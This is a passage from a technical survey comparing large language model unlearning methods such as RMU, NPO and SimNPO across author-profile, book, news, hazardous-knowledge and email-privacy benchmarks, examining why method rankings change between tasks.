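| Zhou and colleagues | 0.67 (extraction strength) | not reported | −0.07 |

In each experiment, the News and Books rankings are nearly unrelated on one measure, but that measure differs between experiments. Knowledge, the measure on which the rankings differ most in the 2024 study, is one of the most stable in the 2026 rerun. In Zhou and colleagues' results, most of the disagreement on utility again comes from one method, UNDIAL, which ranks first on Books but last of the six on News and accounts for five of the eight discordant pairs. With so few methods, whether the News and Books rankings seem to agree depends heavily on whether a method like UNDIAL or Who's Harry Potter is included.

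The papers do not agree on which corpus is harder either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) reports the worst results on News. It sorts 20 method variants by where their effects land, and on News it finds only two kinds, on each of three models. Fifteen variants do almost nothing, and five damage the model everywhere. No variant shifts the model on the news articles without shifting it at least as much on unrelated Wikipedia text. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) reports that its own method, EGUP, struggles more on Books, and attributes this to the novels' longer sequences and richer meaning. But ASU meets both memorization thresholds on Books and only one on News, so which corpus is harder may depend on the method.

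Changing the base model can remove part of the comparison. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved MUSE Books to OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that the original and ideal models hardly differed in knowledge memorization, so it stopped reporting that score. Newer models were presumably trained on a lot of text about Harry Potter before being fine-tuned on the novels. Lee and colleagues chose ICLM-7B to avoid this problem. Without a gap between the original and ideal models, the knowledge bar in the rights holder's rule cannot distinguish a method that removed knowledge of the plot from one that did nothing.

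## Do methods that lead on author profiles or books also lead on hazardous knowledge?

Methods that lead on author profiles or books often do not lead on hazardous knowledge. SimNPO narrowly leads at forgetting invented authors, but RMU usually does better on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where it keeps more of the model's general ability. RMU also does well on one privacy task, leaking fewer personal details from real emails than any of its rivals. Few studies run the same methods on more than one kind of task, so many of these comparisons combine results from separate experiments.

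### Author profiles

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, using the largest TOFU task, which is to forget 20 of the 200 authors. The only unfamiliar method, AltPO, trains the model to prefer invented but plausible answers to the true ones.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of three scores: forgetting, privacy and utility. Forgetting combines four tests of whether the model retains the facts, and a higher score means it retains less. Privacy measures how closely the model's results on four membership inference tests match the retrained model's. Utility combines TOFU's usual utility score with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors, relative to the original model.

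| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
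| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

SimNPO beats RMU by only 0.01 overall, but its lead is larger if the aim is to match the retrained model. The forgetting part of the overall score is higher for a model with less knowledge than the retrained model, which is why the retrained model itself scores only 0.58 overall. RMU benefits from this, with a forgetting score of 0.47. That is 0.16 away from the retrained model's forgetting score, while SimNPO's is 0.01 away. SimNPO also has better privacy and utility scores, so by this standard it beats RMU on all three measures.

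RMU has the lowest utility of the eight methods but comes second on privacy. NPO, a close relative of SimNPO, scores only 0.06 on privacy because it forgets well past the level of the retrained model. The ranking depends so heavily on the privacy score that GradDiff would move from last place to first without it.

Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials, although the ranges they list make only 20 combinations for GradDiff and 24 for SimNPO. They chose each method's best trial by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer would normally have no retrained model to measure privacy against. The trial they chose could therefore be one that over-forgot, and the method could then do badly in the final ranking.

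*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) reports results for the same task and small model, but there RMU has a different weakness. It keeps a TOFU utility of 0.57, against 0.60 for the original model and 0.56 for SimNPO, but it forgets too little. The model still gives the correct answers about forgotten authors an average probability of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for the retrained model and 0.06 for SimNPO. RMU may have run at a gentler setting in this study. The utility score also omits the gibberish check, on which RMU could easily lose points because it scrambles internal representations. In both studies SimNPO ends up closer to the retrained model than RMU does, but only Dorna and colleagues find that RMU loses more utility.

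### Hazardous knowledge

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimNPO and compared it with RMU on WMDP's biology questions. SimNPO cut accuracy to 26%, almost to chance, and left the model's score on MMLU, a test of general ability, at 48%. RMU cut accuracy only to 32% but left MMLU at 57%. NPO cut accuracy as far as SimNPO did but left MMLU at 44%. Neither SimNPO nor RMU is better on both measures, so a developer choosing between them would have to decide whether six more points of forgetting are worth losing nine points on MMLU.

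Later results mostly favour RMU. In their 2025 study of twelve methods, Fan and colleagues found that RMU forgot slightly more than NPO and scored 14 points higher on MMLU. *CALIBURN* (2026) reports results for SimNPO on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after one and two passes through the forget set. After one pass, SimNPO forgets less than RMU and scores lower on MMLU. After two, it forgets more than RMU, but its MMLU score drops to 29%, close to guessing. In *RA²* (2026), NPO with a KL penalty scores two points higher than RMU on MMLU but barely forgets anything.

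All figures below are percentages. The target for WMDP is 25%, and higher is better for MMLU.

| Study | Questions | Method | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 2024 | Biology | RMU | 32 | 57 |
| | | NPO | 26 | 44 |
| | | SimNPO | 26 | 48 |
| Fan and colleagues, 2025 | Biology | RMU | 27 | 60 |
| | | NPO | 28 | 46 |
| *CALIBURN* | Cybersecurity | RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| | | SimNPO, one pass | 34.2 | 54.3 |
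| | | SimNPO, two passes | 25.5 | 28.8 |
| *RA²* | WMDP average | RMU | 27.0 | 56.4 |
| | | NPO + KLR | 52.8 | 58.5 |

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also puts RMU ahead, but by a smaller margin. It scores methods on the cybersecurity questions by the harmonic mean of MMLU accuracy and how far accuracy on those questions has fallen toward chance, as a share of the full drop. RMU scores 0.677 and SimNPO 0.633. With the paper's own add-on, SimNPO rises to 0.674, almost level with RMU. The researchers used a published RMU model without tuning it further, so they gave it no advantage over SimNPO.

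*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) shows no advantage for RMU. Both RMU and NPO reduce biology accuracy to 24.7%, but they also reduce MMLU to about 23%. Models this damaged are useless, so the result doesn't show which method is better. Several of the methods have scores identical to four decimal places, as we would expect if their models answered every question with the same letter. The paper's own method reaches 27.3% on biology and keeps 56.5% on MMLU, so the task can be done without such a large drop in MMLU.

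In the 2026 papers, RMU is either ahead of the NPO family at useful settings or not clearly separated from it. Together with the author-profile results, this suggests that SimNPO and RMU change order between the two tasks, but the evidence is not very secure. The author-profile and hazard results come from different models and scoring rules, and RMU was also applied differently. Dorna and colleagues trained blocks of three layers at several depths, while Shkabrii and colleagues let RMU alter every parameter on TOFU but only parts of layers 5 to 7 on WMDP and MUSE. Unlike SimNPO, NPO is well behind RMU on both author profiles and hazards.

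### Multiple-choice and free-form answers

A model can fail a multiple-choice exam because it lacks the knowledge or because it can no longer answer questions at all. Fan and colleagues therefore tested their twelve methods on WMDP biology, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with both the usual four-option questions and written answers. A second model judged whether each written answer implied the correct option. They also measured utility in both formats, with three multiple-choice exams, including MMLU, and two written-answer tests, one on following instructions and one on school mathematics.

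The methods fall into three families. Five push the model's outputs away from the original ones: GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two versions of NPO meant to make forgetting last longer. Four disturb the model's internal representations: RMU, a related method called representation rerouting, and two reinforced versions of RMU. The other three teach the model to refuse or to answer as if it lacked the knowledge.

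The study charts the family results without tabulating the scores, but it states their order. The family that includes NPO generally produces the most forgetting on both multiple-choice and free-form questions. The refusal family looks weakest on multiple choice, while its free-form results vary widely. Fan and colleagues call NPO and RMU similar on multiple-choice utility, although they differ by 14 points on MMLU alone. On free-form answers, NPO's utility is much lower than RMU's.

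On average across both kinds of test, the representation family best combines forgetting and utility, followed by the refusal family and then the NPO family. The best method is RMU in the representation family, a form of preference training towards refusals (DPO) in the refusal family, and SimNPO in the NPO family. Chongyu Fan and Sijia Liu helped to devise SimNPO, so they had no obvious reason to favour RMU over it.

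The models' scores for the answer letters suggest why NPO loses so much. RMU changes which of the letters A to D scores highest. NPO lowers all four scores to nearly the same level and raises the scores of meaningless tokens above them. In one sample, the NPO model keeps repeating a fragment of text, while the RMU model writes a grammatical but irrelevant sentence.

Refusal training also ranks differently on the two tasks. On author profiles, the two "I don't know" methods score 0.15 and 0.14 overall, far below SimNPO. On hazardous knowledge, the refusal family as a whole ranks above SimNPO's family. This comparison is only suggestive, because Dorna and colleagues include similarity to a retrained model in their ranking, and WMDP has no such model.

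### From books to hazards

Fan and colleagues also ran NPO and RMU on MUSE Books, which allows a comparison within one study. If the aim is to match a model that never saw the novels, RMU is better on both Books and WMDP. On questions about the novels, RMU scores 24.4, close to the 28.9 that the retrained model scored in the original MUSE study, while NPO scores only 2.1. RMU also keeps more utility on Books, 59.6 against 55.3, and removes slightly more on WMDP. The ranking reverses only if methods are judged by how much they remove, because NPO removes more than RMU on Books.

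Compression changes this ranking. Developers often store a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, and Fan and colleagues repeated the tests after reducing the weights to four bits each. The WMDP results hardly changed, with RMU still ahead at 26% accuracy and 56% on MMLU, against 28% and 46% for NPO. On Books, however, RMU's utility fell from 59.6 to 25.8, while NPO's fell only to 48.8. After compression, then, RMU leads on utility for WMDP and NPO leads for Books. NPO's score on questions about the novels also rose from 2.1 to 30.3, almost exactly the retrained model's level. This is a dubious success, because compression cannot teach a model the plot of a novel, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

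In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, RMU, NPO and SimNPO were among the methods that left each of the three models almost unchanged on MUSE News, so news articles give no comparable ranking.

*RA²* provides a wider comparison by running several of the original MUSE methods on WMDP with Zephyr-7B. These methods' results on Books, from the 2024 MUSE study, are shown alongside.

| Method | WMDP accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Books: knowledge | Books: utility |
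|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.9 | 34.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 28.5 | 51.2 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 26.5 | 46.1 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO + KLR | 52.8 | 58.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 24.5 | 24.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 53.8 | 58.9 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

Results for task vectors change the most between Books and WMDP. Task vectors kept the most utility on Books because they barely altered the model, but on WMDP they reduce the model to guessing. GradDiff also does much better on WMDP than on Books. It kept far less utility than gradient ascent with the KL penalty on Books, but keeps five points more on WMDP, with two points less forgetting. Who's Harry Potter leaves most of the targeted knowledge in place on both tasks.

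Excluding plain gradient ascent leaves five methods to rank by utility. Of their ten pairs, five are in the same order on Books and WMDP and five are reversed, so Kendall's tau is zero. Four of the five reversed pairs involve task vectors, and tau rises to 0.67 without that method. Task vectors therefore cause most of the disagreement, as Who's Harry Potter did in the 2024 comparison of News and Books.

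NPO and SimNPO may also change rank between books and hazardous knowledge. In Batorski and Swoboda's results, both methods reduce verbatim copying and knowledge of the novels to zero on MUSE Books, but SimNPO keeps a utility of 48.3 and NPO only 23.7. On WMDP biology, NPO scores 51% on MMLU and SimNPO 44%, while SimNPO is two points better at forgetting. The SimNPO paper reports the opposite order on MMLU, with 48% for SimNPO and 44% for NPO. The order on Books is therefore a better guide to these two methods than the order on hazardous knowledge.

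Part of the explanation may be that SimNPO does less damage to a model's general knowledge when it removes knowledge of novels than when it removes hazardous knowledge. In *CALIBURN*, longer training lowers SimNPO's score on questions about Harry Potter from 36.9 to 21.4, while MMLU accuracy stays at about 60%. On WMDP biology, a second pass lowers accuracy from 54% to 27%, but also lowers MMLU accuracy from 56% to 47%.

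Batorski and Swoboda also tested directly whether success on author profiles carries over to other tasks. They had a language model write new loss functions, trained models with them, and kept and revised the most successful ones. They then took the loss that worked best for forgetting 10 TOFU authors and applied it unchanged to other benchmarks. On WMDP biology, it cut accuracy from 73% to 33%, while MMLU fell only from 65% to 62%. On MUSE News, it left verbatim memorization at 42.2 and knowledge memorization at 64.2, both about twice the retrained model's score. The loss therefore transferred far better to hazardous knowledge than to news articles, even though all the TOFU and MUSE tasks require removing fine-tuned text and WMDP does not.

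### Novels and hazards on the same models

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-controlled comparison of copyright and hazardous knowledge. It tests three methods on Harry Potter, hazardous biology and cybersecurity, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B throughout. RMU moves the model's internal representations of forget-set text to one random point. Representation rerouting (RR) turns those representations away from their original direction. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to answer as the original would if its prompt described it as a novice in the subject.

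Zhu and colleagues tried different settings for each method and averaged the results of the best three. Their score is half the percentage drop in accuracy on the target questions minus half the average percentage drop on MMLU, school mathematics and trivia. Accuracy can fall further on some subjects than on others, so the scores are comparable only within a task.

They also repeated each experiment, replacing the standard forget text (WMDP's expert-selected material or passages from the novels) with textbook-style sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote about the subject.

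| Model and task | Standard text: RMU | RR | ELM | Textbook text: RMU | RR | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biology | 24.5 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 19.7 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 14.7 |
| Mistral, Harry Potter | 13.6 | 31.2 | 7.8 | 31.6 | 32.6 | 22.9 |
| Llama, biology | 28.4 | 26.3 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 21.4 | 12.6 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 18.1 | 22.9 | 13.5 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 9.8 |
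| Llama, Harry Potter | 8.7 | 29.4 | 5.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 16.3 |

With the standard text, the order of RR, RMU and ELM does change. RR comes first on Harry Potter with both Mistral and Llama. On hazardous knowledge, RMU comes first on cybersecurity with Mistral and on biology with Llama, and RR comes first in the other two cases. ELM comes last in every case except cybersecurity with Mistral, where RR comes last, cutting the model's mathematics score from 50% to 4%.

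Most of this disagreement disappears when the methods are given textbook text to forget. RR comes first, RMU second and ELM third in five of the six cases, and in the sixth RMU leads RR by less than a point. RR's score on Mistral cybersecurity also rises from 2.0 to 20.3. Much of the apparent difference between novels and hazards therefore came from the kind of text used.

RR's large lead on Harry Potter with Mistral may also result from an error. The table lists a 37.9% loss of general ability for RMU there, but the three test scores beside that figure imply a loss of about 3%. With a 3% loss, RMU would score about 30.3, less than a point behind RR. The Llama figures are consistent, so RR's 20-point lead on that model stands.

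Both models had learned about Harry Potter during general training, and Zhu and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions to test what the models still knew after unlearning, so the results don't measure word-for-word copying.

### Personal details in real emails

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PrivUn* that RMU, despite its low utility on author profiles, protects real personal data better than the alternatives, though with a serious drawback. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the MUSE news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. They then applied 19 unlearning methods and checked whether the models would reveal details such as email addresses.

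The results below come from the experiment in which each method received 20% of the private data. The leak rates cover only that 20%, except for the original and retrained models, whose rates cover all the private data. The hardest of the three leak tests measures what an active attacker can recover.

| Method | Leaks under direct questions (%) | Leaks in the hardest test (%) | Questions about news | MMLU (%) |
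|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.5 | 60.6 | 27.4 | 52.6 |
| Retrained model | 0.02 | 13.1 | 26.7 | 55.1 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 54.3 | 26.7 | 52.6 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 56.8 | 23.8 | 52.5 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 66.0 | 10.0 | 54.2 |
| "I don't know" training | 16.7 | 67.7 | 29.0 | 52.6 |

Several methods stop leaks under direct questioning, but only RMU comes near the retrained model in the hardest test. RMU also lowers the model's score by about 70% on questions about the news articles, which the model was supposed to retain. Chen and colleagues chose the settings to preserve as much utility as possible, so an unusually aggressive search does not explain the loss.

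MMLU falls by only two points, so it hardly reflects the damage. RMU's good record on hazardous knowledge relies largely on tests of general ability like this one. NPO keeps much more of the news knowledge than RMU does on the emails, but much less of the MMLU score on WMDP. Their ranking on utility therefore reverses, though the two tasks define utility differently. By MMLU alone, NPO's lead on the emails would shrink from 15 points to two.

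How well the forgetting lasts under NPO and RMU also depends on the task. On WMDP, Fan and colleagues found that NPO and its relatives generally resist the return of forgotten knowledge better than RMU and RR do. On the emails, RMU resists much better than NPO. The two studies used different models and tests, but their results are the opposite of what we would expect if RMU were good for hazSardous knowledge and bad for privacy.

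Methods also change rank between privacy tasks. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on 424 TOFU questions about authors' birthplaces and dates of birth. On these, "I don't know" training leaked nothing under direct questions and NPO leaked 6%. On the emails, "I don't know" training leaked 16.7%, more than the original model, and NPO leaked 0.5%. The two methods swap order on all three of the study's leak tests. Both tasks concern personal facts, so the purpose of unlearning cannot by itself explain the change.

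### Which pairs change places

The table lists the main reversals, with the measure on which each one depends.

| Pair | Leader on each task | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO and RMU | SimNPO on author profiles; RMU on hazards at settings that preserve utility | Dorna and colleagues; *CALIBURN* | Separate studies with different models and scores |
| NPO and RMU, by utility after compression | NPO on books; RMU on hazards | Fan and colleagues, 2025 | No reversal on utility before compression |
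| NPO and RMU, by utility | NPO on emails; RMU on hazards | Chen and colleagues; Fan and colleagues, 2025 | Utility means news knowledge in one study and MMLU in the other |
| NPO and RMU, by lasting forgetting | RMU on emails; NPO on hazards | Chen and colleagues; Fan and colleagues, 2025 | Different models and tests |
| NPO and SimNPO, by utility | SimNPO on books; NPO on hazards | Batorski and Swoboda | The SimNPO paper finds the opposite order on hazards |
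| GradDiff and gradient ascent + KLR, by utility | Gradient ascent + KLR on books; GradDiff on hazards | The 2024 MUSE study; *RA²* | Separate studies, and forgetting is not equal |
| RR and RMU | RR on Harry Potter; each wins twice on hazards | Zhu and colleagues | Nearly disappears with textbook-style forget text |
| NPO and "I don't know" training, by leaks | "I don't know" training on author profiles; NPO on emails | Chen and colleagues | Both tasks concern privacy, so it says nothing about hazards |

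## Which properties of the data change the order?

NPO and "I don't know" training swap ranks between two privacy tasks, so subject matter can't explain every reversal. The tasks also differ in how the model learned the unwanted knowledge, in the size and form of the forget set, and in how similar the material to forget is to the material to keep. Few experiments vary one of these properties while holding the rest fixed. Those that come nearest suggest that subject matter has little effect by itself and that similarity has a large effect, especially on RMU.

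### Stories, people and hazards

*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of subject matter most directly. The researchers fine-tuned a single 7-billion-parameter model on 393 invented short stories, 405 invented biographies and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. The invented biographies include fake phone numbers, home addresses and US social security numbers. The task is to unlearn roughly half the documents of each kind and retain the rest. Gradient ascent, GradDiff, gradient ascent + KLR and NPO all ran with the same settings (ten epochs, a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 32).

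Ramakrishna and colleagues report the results as curves over the ten epochs, not in a table. On all three kinds of text, every method except NPO drops to zero, both at completing sentences from the documents and at answering questions about them. Scores drop on the documents to keep as well as on those to forget, though GradDiff later regains some ground on the documents to keep because it continues training on them. NPO also declines towards zero, but it degrades least on all three kinds of text. Changing the subject from stories to people therefore barely changes the order of these four methods.

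However, the experiment had little chance of finding a reversal. Three of the four methods all scored zero, so they could not change rank among themselves. All four also work by lowering the likelihood of the forget set, whereas the reversals in earlier comparisons mostly involved other kinds of method, such as RMU, UNDIAL, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter. The paper also shows one MMLU curve per method, not one for each kind of text, which suggests each run unlearned all three kinds together. If so, damage from unlearning the stories would also have lowered the scores on the biographies.

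Changing the measure reorders the methods more than changing the subject does. On a membership inference test that uses the real biographies, gradient ascent, GradDiff and gradient ascent + KLR all reach the target of 50% (chance level), though GradDiff overshoots it after the seventh epoch. NPO, which preserves the model best, still has a high rate after ten epochs and is the worst at hiding which biographies were in the training data.

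*Hubble* (2025) compares a different set of methods on books and biographies. It pretrains an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 500 billion tokens, with passages from little-known books and invented biographies inserted, some of them 256 times. The task is to forget half of the items that appeared 256 times and keep the other half. *Hubble* uses a grid search to tune three methods: RMU, RR and SatImp, a form of gradient ascent that weights some tokens more than others. No method reaches the target, but SatImp generally comes closest on both books and biographies. These results are also in charts, so the size of its lead is unclear.

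*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods on four benchmarks: TOFU, trivia about Harry Potter, WMDP questions without the answer options, and RWKU, a set of questions about 200 famous people. SCRUB, one of the five methods, trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. Each cell below gives two scores out of 100 for the word overlap between the unlearned model's answers and the original model's. The first score is for forget questions and should be low, and the second is for retain questions and should be high.

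| Method | TOFU | Harry Potter | WMDP | Famous people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 26.6 / 32.3 | 29.1 / 31.1 | 12.2 / 23.4 | 18.3 / 24.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 47.1 / 58.6 | 28.2 / 30.3 | 15.9 / 28.7 | 18.5 / 25.8 |
| NPO | 39.3 / 52.3 | 28.0 / 30.2 | 8.0 / 18.8 | 10.9 / 19.1 |
| NPO + KLR | 45.7 / 57.2 | 27.7 / 29.6 | 8.3 / 19.6 | 12.0 / 21.2 |
| SCRUB | 40.6 / 48.4 | 18.3 / 25.6 | 21.2 / 33.4 | 30.1 / 33.3 |

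The five methods rank in the same order on WMDP as on famous people, by both measures, even though the subjects and base models differ. The two benchmarks about people, famous people and TOFU's invented authors, agree much less, with a Kendall's tau of zero between their rankings by retain overlap.

In both WMDP and RWKU, the models learned the material during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Harry Potter questions also target pretrained knowledge and give a tau of −0.2 against WMDP. But four of the five methods score within two points of one another on the Harry Potter questions, so their order means little. The orders may also reflect how strongly each recipe made the model forget. On every benchmark except TOFU, methods that forget more also retain less of what they should keep, so no method beats another on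 both measures.

### Knowledge from fine-tuning and from pretraining

TOFU and MUSE target fine-tuned knowledge and WMDP targets pretrained knowledge, which might explain why SimNPO leads on author profiles and RMU on hazards.

Fine-tuning changes the weights to make particular sentences more likely, and gradient ascent on the same sentences changes them in roughly the opposite direction. If the model has changed little in between, gradient ascent more or less recovers a model that never saw the text, which is the target on TOFU. The method also trains on the same facts that TOFU tests, so it hardly matters whether the effect spreads to other wordings. NPO and SimNPO work in the same way but shrink the updates as the sentences become less likely. RMU instead pushes the forget-set representations toward a random point, where a retrained model would be unlikely to put them.

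Knowledge from pretraining can't be undone that way. Thousands of papers, textbooks and web pages may explain how a virus enters a cell, each in its own words and surrounded by ordinary biology. The forget set contains only a sample of them. Even after unlearning makes those sentences unlikely, the model may still choose the right answer to a question worded differently. A method that lowers likelihoods has to continue until it affects those other wordings too, and by then it may also have damaged the model's ordinary language.

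RMU works on a middle layer, where passages on one topic probably have similar representations whatever their wording. A model trained to map the forget-set passages to a meaningless point will tend to do the same with a test question on that topic. This fits Ren and colleagues' classification of RMU as a suppression method, and of gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal.

This account fits the results on author profiles and hazards, but those tasks differ in many other ways. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested part of it more directly, on models that handle both images and text. It pairs real people and landmarks with invented ones, which it adds to the model by fine-tuning. The fine-tuned knowledge collapses much faster than the pretrained knowledge. The paper's explanation is that many unlearning algorithms amount to reverse fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025) also treats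 the two cases as separate tasks, and uses celebrities the model already knows well for the pretrained case. Neither paper matches the pretrained and fine-tuned facts exactly, and a difference in difficulty does not by itself change the order of methods.

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which the order does change. The study had two models forget real-world facts from pretraining and, separately, facts about invented business contracts that the models had learned by fine-tuning. Both forget sets consist of questions and answers. The study includes *knowledge editing* methods, which were developed to correct facts in a model but are used here to replace the answer with a refusal. They include WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate memory, and AlphaEdit, which changes the weights only in directions that should leave other knowledge alone.

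Each cell below gives two scores out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, first on forget questions and then on retain questions. The table leaves out two editing methods that ruin the models on both tasks and one that causes hardly any forgetting.

| Method | Llama-2: pretrained | Llama-2: fine-tuned | Mistral: pretrained | Mistral: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 16 / 69 | 0 / 0 | 27 / 76 |
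| GradDiff | 30 / 62 | 25 / 80 | 0 / 52 | 22 / 76 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 0 / 0 | 82 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 34 |
| IdkDPO | 36 / 45 | 18 / 86 | 3 / 43 | 0 / 6 |
| WISE | 28 / 76 | 68 / 94 | 5 / 13 | 5 / 36 |
| AlphaEdit | 8 / 69 | 5 / 25 | 26 / 66 | 5 / 12 |

Plain gradient ascent destroys both Llama-2 and Mistral on pretrained facts but works tolerably on fine-tuned ones, as the account predicts. AlphaEdit instead does better on pretrained facts. With Llama-2, it keeps more than two thirds of the answers it should retain on pretrained facts, but only a quarter on fine-tuned ones. When methods are scored by retain overlap minus forget overlap, their rankings on pretrained and fine-tuned facts are practically unrelated (Kendall's tau is −0.13 for Llama-2 and −0.07 for Mistral).

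On Llama-2, the ranking of GradDiff and IdkDPO reverses completely. GradDiff is better at both forgetting and retention on pretrained facts, while IdkDPO is better at both on fine-tuned facts. The reversal does not appear on Mistral, because IdkDPO ruins that model on the fine-tuned task.

The comparison is imperfect because the two forget sets cover different facts, and the pretrained set has 40 questions while the fine-tuned set has 20. At a fixed number of epochs, twice as many questions would mean twice as many updates, and gradient ascent does more damage the longer it runs. The study also leaves out RMU, so it does not test whether RMU is especially suited to pretrained knowledge.

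*Hubble* includes RMU, which trails SatImp there even though the model learned the text during pretraining. But each item was a fixed sequence repeated 256 times in the training data, not a topic scattered over many documents. If the account is right, whether the target is a set of particular sequences or a diffuse topic matters more than the stage of training.

Varied wording alone is unlikely to explain why likelihood-lowering methods fail on WMDP. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on identical facts and varied only the text that conveyed them. Unlearning was more effective when the model had been taught several paraphrases of each fact. It was much harder when a fact to forget shared a passage with facts to keep. Papers on dangerous viruses contain many such passages, since they also cover ordinary biology.

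When a model learned the data also matters. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), copies of three models went through the same four fine-tuning stages, but the stage to unlearn, a set of safety refusals, came first, second, third or last. Identical unlearning then affected copies of the same model differently. *Hubble* reports that, in smaller models, text that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining left no measurable memory at the end, and text from the last quarter left the most. TOFU and MUSE always add the forget set in the final stage, so a method's rank there may not hold for text that the model learned earlier.

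### The size and form of the forget set

Forget sets range from 40 short questions on the smallest TOFU task to about 1.1 million tokens on MUSE Books. They also differ in form. In the set-up that Shkabrii and colleagues describe, the training loss covers only the answer tokens on TOFU, but covers every token in passages of 2,048 tokens on MUSE and 512 tokens on WMDP.

Most tokens in a long passage are ordinary words that the model must also predict in other text. Methods that lower the likelihood of every token might therefore damage general ability more when unlearning documents than when unlearning question-answer pairs. RMU might do less damage because its retain term penalizes changes to the representations of ordinary text. This is conjecture, since none of these benchmarks contains the same facts in both forms.

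Two experiments show that the form of the data can change the order of the methods. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the disagreement between the Harry Potter and hazardous-knowledge rankings by giving every method textbook-style sentences to forget. Li, Wang and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT, the two editing methods that ruined the models above. Both fail when they have to forget a long series of questions. But when the researchers joined several questions into one, with a single refusal as the answer, both methods beat all the ordinary unlearning methods in the study. The facts to forget stayed the same, so the change in format alone moved the two methods from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

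The evidence that forget set size alone changes the order is weaker. With a fixed number of epochs, a larger forget set means more updates, so training settings that suit 40 questions may be far too aggressive for 400. Methods could therefore change rank between small and large forget sets because of poor tuning rather than size itself.

### When what must go resembles what must stay

The largest gap between two methods comes from an experiment on closeness. Shkabrii and colleagues built a benchmark called bioS with 1,024 invented people. Each person has one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors, and 16 people have each of the 64 combinations, so a person's major gives no clue to their occupation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about both attributes. The model then had to forget the occupations of 256 people and keep their majors. The test questions use new wordings,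 and random guessing would get 12.5% of them right.

RMU and PINT both bring accuracy on the occupations close to chance. But RMU cuts accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT keeps it at 97%. These are averages over three runs, and tuning RMU's layers and other settings did not remove the gap.

RMU's forgetting loss helps explain the damage. Take $m$ forget-set representations $z_1,\dots,z_m$ with average $\bar z$. The average squared distance to the random target $cu$ splits into two parts:

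$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\|z_j-cu\|_2^2=\|\bar z-cu\|_2^2+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\|z_j-\bar z\|_2^2.$$

The first part moves the average representation to the target. The second shrinks the differences between the representations until the representations collapse to a single point. Those differences distinguish one person from another, and recalling a person's major requires that information as much as recalling their occupation does.

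Questions about the two attributes share the person's name and much of their wording, so a model trained to break down on one kind will tend to break down on the other. RMU's retain term should prevent this, but it has to preserve the model's activations on nearly the same inputs for which the forgetting term changes them.

PINT's forgetting loss can reach zero without that collapse. Each major appears equally often with each occupation, so the representations could separate people by major and still be independent of occupation.

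The same balance makes bioS an unusually favourable test for PINT, whose inventors also designed the benchmark. Real facts about a person are seldom independent, so a method that removes all knowledge of someone's occupation may have to remove some knowledge of their education. The published comparison covers only RMU and PINT, so it shows that RMU can fail badly on closely related facts, but not whether NPO or SimNPO would do better.

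RMU has a similar weakness on WMDP, although it doesn't show in the overall MMLU score. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) list RMU's published scores by subject. They also list scores for SSD, which weakens the parameters most important to the forget set, and for their own filter, which blocks hazardous questions without changing the model. All figures are percentages.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU overall | College biology | Virology | Computer security |
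|---|---|---|---|---|---|
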